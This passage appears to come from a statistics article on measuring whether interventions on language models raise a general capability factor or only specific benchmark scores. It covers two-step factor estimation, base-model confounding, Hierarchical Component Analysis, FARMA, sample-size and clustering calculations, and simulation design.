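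### Fitting the factor first

Fitting the measurement and structural parts together lets the intervention's effects influence the loadings. Burt called this interpretational confounding in 1976 and proposed estimating the measurement part first, then holding it fixed. Rosseel revived the idea for structural equation models in *Why we may not need SEM after all* (2018), and Rosseel and Loh developed it into a general method, "structural after measurement", in 2022. Researchers had meanwhile developed similar two-step methods for models that sort people into unobserved classes, as *Two-step estimation of latent trait models* (2023) describes.

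The difference matters when the assumptions about specific effects are wrong. Take the earlier intervention that does not change g but adds 2 to benchmarks 1 and 2. An analyst who assumes that there are no specific effects will get these estimates in a large study:

| | Benchmarks 1 and 2 | Benchmarks 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gain | 2 | 0 |
| True general effect | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated general effect, joint fitting | About 1.9 | About 0.7 |
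| Estimated general effect, factor fitted first | 1 | 1 |

Joint fitting reduces the loadings of benchmarks 3 and 4 from 0.8 to about 0.3, because a factor that mostly reflects benchmarks 1 and 2 explains the gains better. Fitting the factor first keeps the loadings at 0.8 if the analyst subtracts each arm's average from the scores beforehand. The estimated effects are still wrong, but they refer to the same general factor as before the intervention, and the mismatch with the observed gains is easy to see.

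Supporters of the two-step approach have also argued that mistakes in one part of the model spread less to the others. Robitzsch (2022), in *Comparing the Robustness of the Structural after Measurement (SAM) Approach*, tested this with derivations and simulations and found that the two-step approach was generally no more robust than joint estimation to unmodelled error correlations. This makes sense for the mathematics example above, because if the error covariance distorts the loadings in the first step, holding them fixed in the second preserves the distortion.

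Croon's correction is an older version of the same idea and starts from ordinary factor scores. Yves Rosseel (2019) described it in an online discussion as a special case of the two-step approach. The analyst computes a factor score, uses the fitted measurement model to work out how much error it contains, and removes that error from the variances and covariances before running the regression. For the average of benchmarks 2, 3 and 4, the variance within an arm is 0.76, of which 0.12 is error. The corrected slope for benchmark 1 is 0.64 / (0.76 − 0.12) = 1, and multiplying it by the rise of 0.4 in the general case gives the correct effect.

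The correction works even when benchmark 1 is part of the score. The average of all four benchmarks has a variance of 0.73 and a covariance of 0.73 with benchmark 1. Benchmark 1's own error contributes 0.09 to the covariance, and the four errors together contribute 0.09 to the variance. Subtracting 0.09 from each gives a slope of 0.64 / 0.64 = 1. But the correction removes only error, so if benchmark 1 leaked, the average still rises by 0.1 and the analyst still reports a false general effect of 0.1.

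Two-step methods are probably most useful for complicated factor structures. According to *A Structural After Measurement Approach to Bifactor Predictive Models*, models that predict an outcome from a general factor and several narrower ones often behave as if the data could not determine all their parameters. In its simulations, fitting the factors first produced usable estimates more often than fitting the whole model at once. The standard errors in the second step need to account for uncertainty from the first, a problem that Can and Rosseel (2025) examine.

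### When the base model moves both g and the scores

The base model can confound the slope on g, as release date did in the earlier example, even if the analyst measures g perfectly. Suppose half of the models in each arm are fine-tunes of base model A and half of base model B. The B models average one unit higher on g, and B's pretraining data contained questions from benchmark 1, which adds 0.4 to their scores on that benchmark. The slope on g is then 0.9 instead of 0.8, and the estimated general effect in the general case is 0.45.

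A structural equation model gives the same wrong answer and fits the data perfectly. The leak raises benchmark 1's covariance with each of the other benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.72, which is exactly what a loading of 0.9 would produce, so no fit index can reveal the mistake. The analyst can correct it by subtracting each base model's average from the scores of its fine-tunes, so that all comparisons are between fine-tunes of the same base model.

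Scale can also affect both g and single benchmarks. In *AI Cartography*, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an increase of 1.05 in g and a further increase of 0.52 in the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, though the second estimate was much less stable. If the second increase is real, comparing models of different sizes attributes to g some knowledge that larger models have for other reasons. The account that submitted a model, together with whether the model was still available, explained about 9% of the variance in scores, more than the model's architecture did (4%). Submitters differ in their data and training methods, which could affect both g and single benchmarks.

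Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, studied how much the base model matters on the same leaderboard. They identified the base model for 3,360 of 4,576 models. Across the full set, three principal components explained about 97% of the variance in the six scores. When they computed the components separately for each of the eight most common base models, five gave roughly the same result, but fine-tunes of Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B followed different patterns.

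Knowing the base model also helped with prediction. Jin and colleagues hid half of the scores on three benchmarks for fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B and then predicted them. For 19 of the 20 possible choices of three benchmarks, they got smaller errors by using only other fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B than by using the whole leaderboard.

Release date is harder to separate from the base model. The components differed sharply between models uploaded in 2023 and those uploaded in 2024, which is consistent with Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' finding that training models for benchmark tasks became more common after November 2023. But models uploaded in different years also tend to have different base models. A similar difference between groups of models with different sizes and amounts of training data turned out to come from which base models each group happened to include.

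Adjusting for a single measure of scale is not enough either. After adjusting for pretraining compute, Jin and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning raises scores by 13.9 points on IFEval and 3.7 on MATH but lowers them by 4.4 on MMLU-Pro. They caution that these figures are causal effects only if developers apply the same mix of fine-tuning methods to every base model. If developers prefer Qwen models for mathematics projects, for example, the estimates will mix the effect of fine-tuning with that of the base model.

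### Hierarchical Component Analysis

Jin and colleagues use the differences between base models as a source of information. Their method, Hierarchical Component Analysis, assumes that three unobserved capabilities produce the six scores, and that the capabilities affect each other in a fixed order. For base model $k$,

$$z = A_k z + \text{noise}_k \qquad\qquad x = Gz$$

where $z$ holds the three capabilities and $x$ the six scores. The matrix $A_k$ describes how earlier capabilities affect later ones, and it can differ between base models. The mixing matrix $G$, which turns capabilities into scores, has to be the same for all of them. The method has four steps:

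1. Within each base model, independent component analysis splits the scores into three statistically independent sources. Independence is a stronger requirement than the zero correlation of principal components, and it picks out a unique set of sources if they do not follow a normal distribution.
2. The first capability depends only on its own source. The combination of scores that recovers this source must therefore be the same for every base model, apart from its scale, and this shared combination defines the first capability.
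3. After removing the first combination, the method looks for a second one that the base models share, and then a third.
4. Independent component analysis does not put the sources in order, so the method tries every ordering and keeps the one that comes closest to independent sources.

The best result came from Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, four base models with more than 150 fine-tunes each. The first factor mainly reflects BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, and the researchers call it general capability. They call the second instruction-following and the third mathematical reasoning. Their main conclusion is that instruction-following improves mathematical reasoning.

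Even with perfect data, the method recovers each factor only up to a mixture with earlier ones. Suppose the true third factor is $z_3 = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \text{noise}$. The method cannot distinguish it from $z_3 + b z_2$, for any number $b$, and

$$z_3 + b z_2 = w_1 z_1 + (w_2 + b)\,z_2 + \text{noise}$$

The effect of the second factor on the third can therefore have any size, depending on which mixture the analyst chooses. Only the differences between base models are fixed, because the same $b$ applies to all of them. This ambiguity closely resembles the shift between $a$ and the specific effects. Jin and colleagues resolved it by choosing, for each factor, the mixture that best matched a single benchmark.

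### Does instruction-following improve mathematics?

That choice made the third factor almost identical to the MATH score, which has a weight of 1.00, while no other benchmark's weight exceeds 0.04. In the second factor, IFEval has a weight of 0.93, but MATH also has a weight of 0.77. The supposed effect of instruction-following on mathematics is therefore partly a relation between the MATH score and itself.

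This is the part-whole problem again, and its effect can be large. If IFEval and MATH scores were unrelated and equally variable, the slope of MATH on a factor with these two weights would be 0.77 / (0.93² + 0.77²) = 0.53. The reported effects are about 0.3 for the Llama models and 0.54 to 0.59 for the Qwen models. This does not prove the reported effect is an artifact, since the method also requires nearly independent sources, but the reported numbers do not measure how much a model's mathematics improves when it gets better at following instructions.

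An experiment provides a better test. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on IFEval's own instructions, with answers written by GPT-4, and measured the scores again. If the second factor affects the third as reported, the rise in IFEval implies a specific rise in MATH. The last column shows this implied rise, calculated from the published weights assuming the other four scores do not change.

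| Base model | IFEval, before and after | MATH, before and after | Change in MATH | Change the causal model implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% | 0 | +12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% | +5 | +17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% | +3 | +16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% | −1 | (not in the model) |

Only the Qwen models improved on MATH, and by much less than the causal model implies. The two models with the largest gains on IFEval did not improve on MATH. However, the experiment reports only one fine-tuned version of each model, without error bars. The training also used IFEval's own instructions, so part of the gain on IFEval may be memorization. The causal model could still be right about a broader kind of instruction-following that this fine-tuning hardly changed.

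The gains in the Qwen models may not be gains in mathematics either. A model has to present its answer in the right form to get credit on MATH, and Jin and colleagues suggest that better instruction-following could raise the score this way. They also point out that the leaderboard's instruction-tuned models, excluding those specialized for mathematics, score on average 6 to 26 points higher on MATH than the three Llama and Qwen base models. But developers train such models on many kinds of data, often including some mathematics, so their scores can't isolate the effect of instruction-following.

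The causal model also changes with the choice of fine-tunes and base models. After the researchers removed fine-tunes that performed worse than their base models, the effect of the second factor on the third no longer had the same sign in all four groups. When they instead added two smaller base models, the effect remained positive, so they consider it stable. But the first factor changed from general reasoning to a trade-off between general reasoning and specialized skills. On an older version of the leaderboard, with different benchmarks and base models, the first factor most resembled TruthfulQA. An analyst would want to use the first factor as g, so its instability is a serious obstacle to using the method for mediation.

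### Many noisy measures instead of a few good ones

In *Causal Mediation Analysis with High-Dimensional Surrogates*, Yadav, Bo and colleagues (2026) present a method called Factor-Adjusted Regression for Mediation Analysis (FARMA). It averages over so many measures that the measurement error nearly disappears, instead of modeling the error in each one.

With a fixed number of noisy measures, the data generally do not determine the mediated effect unless the analyst imposes strong restrictions, such as the uncorrelated errors that a structural equation model assumes. FARMA allows errors to correlate as long as no pattern of correlation spreads across a large part of the measures, but it requires the number of measures to grow. Yadav and colleagues prove that, when only the mediator is unobserved, the remaining error is at most a constant divided by the number of measures.

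The method splits the sample in half and uses one half to find the principal components of the measures. In the other half, it computes each case's component scores and uses regressions to estimate the average outcome that treated cases would have had if their mediators had stayed at the untreated level. Comparing this estimate with the average outcomes in the two arms gives the general and specific effects. The method then swaps the halves, repeats these steps, and averages the results.

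Yadav and colleagues tested FARMA on simulated data with three true factors, 500 to 2,500 cases and 500 to 5,000 measures. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 93% to 96% of simulations. Using seven components instead of three did not worsen the results, but using too few caused lasting bias in some settings. Their proof that the intervals are valid assumes more measures than cases, but the intervals also worked with 500 measures and 2,500 cases, so that condition is probably stricter than necessary.

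They also applied the method to 649 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, to learn whether depressive symptoms impair thinking by causing oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage to cells. Oxidative stress is hard to measure directly, so they used 3,206 chemical marks on DNA as noisy measures of it. People with depressive symptoms scored 3.6 points worse on a cognitive test, but only 0.04 points of this difference was mediated by the DNA marks (confidence interval −0.51 to 0.49). They caution that the selected marks may not capture the relevant biology.

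A dozen benchmarks is far outside the range of these simulations, but the running example gives a rough idea of how much of the general effect the average would miss. With 12 such benchmarks, it would miss 4% in a varied set of models, which is tolerable. Among fine-tunes of one base model, where g has a variance of 0.1 and the errors are as large as before, it would miss 32%. With 500 such benchmarks, it would miss only 1% even among fine-tunes.

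FARMA assumes that the intervention affects the measures only through the unobserved factors, which makes every benchmark an anchor. If one benchmark leaks, its influence shrinks as the analyst adds clean ones. But adding benchmarks does not reduce the bias if the share that leak stays the same. If a quarter of the benchmarks leak and each of those gains 0.4, the average rises by 0.1 and the false general effect is about 0.1, whether there are 12 benchmarks or 12,000.

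Questions from the same benchmark share a format, a subject and often a grader, so their errors are correlated. Treating each question as a separate measure therefore wouldn't turn a dozen benchmarks into thousands of independent measures. With enough questions, FARMA would treat the strength specific to each benchmark as another factor and count any gain that passed through it as mediated. The result would be the effect through all the factors combined, including the benchmark-specific ones.

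## How many models a credible estimate needs

Fine-tunes of the same base model are not independent, and neither are questions from the same benchmark. An analyst planning a study must therefore choose three numbers. The number of models determines the precision of the estimates, the number of benchmarks determines the reliability of the factor score, and the number of independent base models determines how far the result applies beyond the models tested. Adding models does not remove the biases described in earlier sections.

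### Detecting a rise in general capability

The path from the intervention to g is usually the harder one to detect when the models are unrelated. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With $n$ unrelated models in two equal arms, the standard error of $a$ is $2/\sqrt{n}$ when g has a variance of 1, so

$$n = \frac{4 \times 2.8^2}{a^2}$$

In the general case of the running example, $a$ is 0.5 and the analyst needs about 126 models if g can be observed. With a factor score, the analyst needs that number divided by the score's reliability.

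| Benchmarks in the factor score | Reliability | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 196 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 149 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 133 |
| (g observed) | 1 | 126 |

The number of models needed depends much more on the size of the effect than on the number of benchmarks. With three benchmarks, halving $a$ to 0.25, a gain of about four percentage points on each benchmark, quadruples the number of models needed to about 600.

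Few developers could train even 149 unrelated models. A cheaper design makes two fine-tunes of each base model, one with the intervention and one without, and compares them within each pair. Suppose that g correlates at 0.9 between two fine-tunes of the same base model. The difference in g within a pair then has a variance of only 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, because most of what makes models differ in g cancels. The analyst needs

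$$\frac{2.8^2 \times 0.2}{0.5^2} \approx 6.3$$

pairs, or 7 in practice.

Pairing helps less when the analyst has to use a factor score, because independent errors in the two models' scores do not cancel. With three benchmarks, the difference in factor scores has a variance of 0.64 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.12 = 0.37, about two thirds of which is error, so the number of pairs needed rises to about 18. It would fall to about 9 if the two fine-tunes also shared 90% of their lasting strengths and weaknesses on individual benchmarks.

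These numbers are too low because the formula assumes the spread of the differences is known, while an analyst with 7 pairs has to estimate it from 7 differences. A t-test accounts for this and has only about 70% power with 7 pairs. Reaching 80% power takes 9 pairs if g is observed and about 20 if g is estimated from three benchmarks.

### Why pairing makes the other path harder

The second regression estimates how much a benchmark score changes with g, so it needs models that differ in g. Pairing removes most of those differences. The table compares the two designs, using three benchmarks for the factor score and a fourth as the outcome.

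| What the analyst wants to detect | Unrelated models | Pairs that share a base model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of T on g, g observed | 126 models | 7 pairs |
| Effect of T on the factor score | 149 models | 18 pairs |
| Relation of g to the outcome, g observed | 11 models | 50 pairs |
| Relation of the factor score to the outcome | 13 models | 147 pairs |

A study of unrelated models that is large enough to detect the first path will easily detect the second, but with pairs, the second path requires about eight times as many pairs as the first. An analyst who stopped at 18 pairs would probably find that the intervention raised the factor score but could say little about how much of the gain on the outcome benchmark that rise explained. The slope would also be attenuated, as described earlier, because the reliability of a within-pair difference is only 0.35.

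One compromise is to estimate the first path within pairs and the second between base models, because g varies much more between base models than within pairs. But this brings back the confounding by the base model described in the previous section.

Measuring an effect also takes more models than detecting it. With 149 unrelated models and three benchmarks, the estimated general effect in the running example would average 0.34, with a typical 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.58. Narrowing that interval to ±0.1 would take about 870 models. An analyst who wants to report the share mediated, not just the presence of a general effect, should plan for roughly that many.

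### Testing the product of the two paths

The general effect is a product of two coefficients, and a test of it has to allow for uncertainty in both. Write $z_a$ and $z_b$ for each coefficient divided by its standard error. The Sobel test combines them into

$$z = \frac{z_a z_b}{\sqrt{z_a^2 + z_b^2}}$$

and calls the product significant if $z$ exceeds 1.96 in size. This treats the product as normally distributed, although it is skewed when the coefficients are small relative to their standard errors. If $z_a$ and $z_b$ are both 2.5, each path is clearly significant, but the Sobel statistic is only 1.77.

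The joint-significance test requires only that both paths be significant. It has more power than the Sobel test but doesn't produce a confidence interval. The bootstrap produces one by repeatedly drawing models from the data with replacement, recalculating the product of the two path coefficients each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results. When several models share a base model, the analyst should resample base models, each with all its fine-tunes, or the interval will be too narrow.

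Matthew Fritz and David MacKinnon published the best-known table of sample sizes for mediation in 2007, and repliSIMS's *Replication Report* describes a project to reproduce it. When both paths have a standardized size of 0.39, which Fritz and MacKinnon class as medium, the joint-significance test needs 74 cases for 80% power and one form of bootstrap needs 78. *Career awareness as a mediator between communication skills and entrepreneurial tendencies* reports that another form, the bias-corrected bootstrap, needs about 71 and has the highest power of the common tests. Its higher power comes partly from a false-positive rate that is somewhat above 5% in some settings.

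*School-based group interpersonal therapy for adolescents with depression in Nepal*, a trial protocol, quotes a minimum of 148 cases from the same table when both paths are 0.26. On this standardized scale, the running example's $a$ of 0.5 becomes 0.25, because T has a standard deviation of 0.5 when the arms are the same size. The example needs only 126 models with g observed because its second path is so strong, which is also why the choice of test hardly matters there. With 149 models, $z_a$ would be about 2.8 and $z_b$ about 13, so the Sobel statistic would be 2.7.

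Detecting a mediated effect can take a smaller sample than detecting the total effect it is part of. *Power Anomalies in Testing Mediation* points out that this happens even when the two effects are identical. In the general case, detecting the total gain of 0.4 on benchmark 1 takes about 196 models, compared with 149 for the general effect, because the errors peculiar to benchmark 1 add noise to the total. An analyst who tested for a general effect only when the total gain was significant would miss some real general effects.

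The same article reports that a mediated effect is often easier to detect than a direct effect of equal size. In the running example, however, the general effect is harder to detect than the specific effect because it depends on a fairly small shift in g. In the leaked-benchmark case, regression with a held-out factor score needs about 91 models to detect the specific effect of 0.4, close to the 94 needed for the simple contrast between benchmark 1 and the others.

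No single sample size suits every structural equation model. Wolf and colleagues (2013) simulated models that varied in the number of factors and measures, the strength of loadings and paths, and the amount of missing data. The required sample ranged from 30 to 460 cases. More measures per factor generally reduced it, so a bigger model doesn't always need more data.

They also warn against common rules of thumb, such as ten cases for every estimated parameter. A statistical model of the running example with one anchor has 12 parameters besides the intercepts, so the rule would require 120 AI models. It would require the same number if they were all fine-tunes of one base model, even though the loadings would then be much harder to estimate.

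### When models share a base model

All the calculations for unrelated models overstate the information in a typical leaderboard, because fine-tunes of the same base model resemble each other. Survey statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, the fraction of the variance that lies between groups. For an average across models, $n$ models in families of equal size $m$ carry as much information as

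$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The denominator is called the design effect.

Suppose an analyst collects 1,600 models, 400 from each of four families, and the intraclass correlation $\rho$ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 399 × 0.5 = 200.5, so the effective sample size is about 8. Collecting 16,000 models from the same four families would still give about 8, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of families divided by $\rho$. If the 1,600 models came from 400 families instead, with four models in each, the effective sample size would be 640. Even a weak correlation matters when families are large. If $\rho$ were 0.05, the original 1,600 models would have an effective sample size of only about 76.

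How much this affects a mediation study depends on which models received the intervention. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the need to adjust for clusters depends on how the cases were sampled and how the treatment was assigned, and that correlation within clusters is not a sufficient reason to adjust.

A change in pretraining applies to a base model and all its fine-tunes. If 90% of the variance in g lies between base models, as in the paired design above, detecting an $a$ of 0.5 requires at least 113 base models, however many fine-tunes the analyst makes of each. But the analyst can apply a fine-tuning stage to half of the models in every family, so that the differences between families cancel. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the 1,600 models would then give as precise an estimate of the stage's effect as 3,200 unrelated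 ones.

That last figure assumes that the intervention has the same effect in every family. Jin and colleagues' instruction-following experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since the same kind of fine-tuning changed MATH scores by between −1 and +5 points across four base models. Suppose the effect on g averages 0.5 across base models, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Unlimited fine-tunes of four base models would show the effect in those four almost exactly. But the 95% confidence interval for the average effect across base models of that kind would typically run from 0.1 to 0.9, and only testing more base models could narrow it.

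Standard corrections for clustering also work poorly with few clusters. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters from Cameron and Miller, and reports that tests on panels of 11 to 20 models, with each model treated as a cluster, have false positive rates of 8% to 12% at a nominal 5% level. *Required sample size to detect mediation in 3-level implementation studies* simulated mediation in organizations made up of smaller groups of people. In its main set of 17,496 designs, none with fewer than 40 organizations had adequate power, and the number of organizations mattered more than the number of groups or people within them. The simulated effects operate at the level of whole organizations, so the results are a better guide to studies of pretraining than to studies of paired fine-tunes.

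The Nepal protocol handles clustering by converting a planned sample of 46 schools, with about a dozen students each and an intraclass correlation of 0.07, into an effective sample of about 300. It compares that number with the 148 from Fritz and MacKinnon's table, which leaves a margin in case clustering affects a mediated effect more than the conversion assumes.

### How dependent language models are

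The evidence on shared ancestry mostly concerns mistakes on individual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. Sharing an architecture raised that agreement by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

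Other studies turn such correlations into effective sample sizes. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models voted on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. Their votes correlated at about 0.52, making the five equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found similar correlations in the errors that different models made when estimating rough quantities, mostly between 0.56 and 0.60 but 0.37 on one of its four data sets. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within model families than between them, so shared ancestry is not always detectable in errors on a particular task.

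An analyst should not use any of these correlations in the formula for a mediation study, because a question that every model misses lowers all the scores equally and does not change the comparison between arms. The analyst should instead use how closely models in the same family resemble each other in g and in their scores on single benchmarks, after adjusting for the intervention. The analyst has to estimate this from the models in the study, which requires knowing which ones are related.

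Developers do not always disclose when their models are related. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Some methods infer ancestry from a model's outputs. PhyloLM treats a prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's reply as a variant of that gene, then calculates a genetic distance between models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applied PhyloLM to 30 models, using 128 prompts and 32 replies to each. It computed confidence intervals by resampling models instead of pairs, which is correct because all 435 pairs come from the same 30 models. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree from similar distances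 and generally recovered known lines of descent, such as Llama 2 to Llama 3, without using release dates. An analyst could use such a tree to group models whose origins are unknown.

More fundamentally, models on a leaderboard are not a random sample from any population. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the set of models changes quickly. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary across repeated samples from the same source, and it is unclear what another sample would mean for a leaderboard. Randomly assigning an intervention within a fixed set of base models avoids this problem, but the conclusion then applies only to those models.

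### A cautionary study and its neighbours

Missing scores can greatly reduce the number of models a study can use. Krakauer's study of the general factor over time began with 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but developers had not reported most of the scores. Krakauer gives the coverage as 42%, although the 246 scores he counts out of a possible 546 would be 45%. Only 19 models had scores on all five core benchmarks.

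Which scores were missing depended on when a model was released. Early models had no scores on benchmarks that did not exist yet, and developers of later models had often stopped reporting scores on older ones. Dropping models with incomplete scores therefore changes which period the data describe.

Among the 19 complete models, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance. After Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend over time, it explained 77%. The finding that one component dominates is secure, because the component easily passed his comparison with randomly shuffled scores. Its weights were also fairly stable. Dropping any one model rotated the component by at most 5.6 degrees, which would hardly change the factor scores.

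Krakauer also claims that the general factor rose and then fell. He divided the models into four periods and analyzed four benchmarks in each. The periods contained 3, 8, 7 and 4 models, and the first component explained 79%, 92%, 80% and 64% of the variance, respectively.

Three or four models are too few to support such percentages. With three models, two components always explain all the variance, so the first must explain at least half. Random scores on four benchmarks would give the first component 72% on average, close to the 79% that Krakauer found. With four models, random scores would give roughly 60%, compared with his 64%. The data are not pure noise, however, because the correlations averaged 0.72 with three models and 0.43 with four, while correlations between random scores would average zero. Krakauer acknowledges that his shuffling test cannot be applied to the period with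 four models, and he calls the apparent second factor in that period descriptive.

The two larger periods still have only eight and seven models. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 in the eight-model period to 0.73 in the seven-model period. For a single pair of benchmarks, the 95% confidence intervals around those values would be 0.53 to 0.98 and −0.05 to 0.96. Averaging over six pairs reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but all six come from the same few models. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers' growing specialization, which is plausible, but the data do not rule out chance.

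His study did not estimate the effect of an intervention. If someone had randomly assigned half of 19 such models to an intervention that raised g by 0.5, a three-benchmark factor score would have detected the rise only about one time in six.

Most other studies of the general factor have more models, though the number of independent ones is often unclear.

| Study | Models analyzed | Benchmarks or tasks | Variance explained by the largest factor or component | Origin of the models |
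|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 of 39 | 5 of 14 | 90% | The 39 came from 7 organizations |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of the shared variance | Released from June 2021 to January 2023 |
| Ren and colleagues | 27 base, 26 chat | 12 | 78.3% and 70.8% | Base and chat models analyzed separately |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% | 21 families |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% | Each is a model at one reasoning setting |
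| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | One public leaderboard |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 of 3,862 | 12 | 65.6% | Near-duplicates removed |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the shared variance | A leaderboard with 64 architectures |

Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of their models as redundant, which suggests that a raw count can greatly exaggerate how much independent information a sample contains. Kearns kept nearly all of his, so his sample, though seven times as large as theirs, may not contain seven times as much information. His sample also overlaps almost completely with the 4,576 models that Jin and colleagues analyzed, because both came from the same leaderboard. Agreement between those two studies is therefore not a replication on new models.

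These collections are large enough to supply weights and rough loadings for a factor score, but they do not reduce the number of treated and untreated models a mediation study needs.

### Simulating the study before running it

Formulas like those above cover simple designs. A real study may have families of unequal size, missing scores and benchmarks that share a format, and the easiest way to find out how many models it needs is to simulate it. *OpenWMB*, which describes a set of memory tests, sets out the usual procedure: generate many artificial data sets from known values, analyze each one, and compare the results with those values. For a benchmark study, the steps would be:

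1. Choose values for the intervention's effect on g, its specific effects, the loadings and the error variances. Choose how much g and the intervention's effect vary between base models and within them.
2. Generate scores for the planned number of base models, fine-tunes and benchmarks, and delete scores in the pattern expected in the real data.
3. Run the whole planned analysis on the artificial scores, including any steps that choose weights or anchor benchmarks.
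4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times with new random numbers.
5. Calculate the average error of the estimates, how often the 95% confidence intervals contain the true value, whether the reported standard errors match the actual spread of the estimates, and the power.

With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. *OpenWMB* also follows earlier advice to run each simulation twice with different random seeds, to check that the results are stable.

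The values in the first step should come from earlier studies or from the smallest effect that would matter to the developer. *Professional identity and self-rated caregiving performance among work-integrated childcare trainees* instead took the true values from its own fitted model. After collecting data from 318 people, the study simulated a mediation model at five sample sizes and found a power of 0.99 at 318 and 0.81 at 150. If chance had inflated the estimated effect, it would have inflated the simulated power too.

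A simulation should also set the reliability of the factor score deliberately. Lee (2026), in *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data*, examined 25 common ways of generating artificial test questions and found that they implied reliabilities from 0.52 to 0.93. Researchers who copied one of them could simulate a much more or less reliable test than they intended. Lee proposes choosing the reliability first and then multiplying all the questions' slopes by the number that produces it.

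The linear model in the running example makes this simpler. For an average of $k$ equally good benchmarks with reliability $r$, the analyst sets the error variance of each benchmark to

$$\text{Var}(e) = k\,\lambda^2\,\text{Var}(u)\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

Three benchmarks with loadings of 0.8 and a variance of 0.1 in g reach the target reliability of 0.35 when each benchmark has a unique variance of 0.36. Repeating the simulation at reliabilities of 0.35 and 0.75 would cover the two assumptions that earlier calculations made about fine-tunes of one base model.

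Lee also simulated a treatment whose effect differed from question to question. Power rose with reliability, but an analysis that ignored those differences produced too many false positives at every level of reliability, which a power calculation alone would not reveal.

The simulation should therefore include cases where the planned method might fail. Suppose the analyst plans to use a factor score that contains all four benchmarks, and simulates the leaked-benchmark case, where the true general effect is 0. With 200 models, about 13% of simulated studies would falsely find a significant general effect, and the 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value 87% of the time. With 2,000 models, the false finding would appear in 74% of studies, and coverage would fall to 26%.
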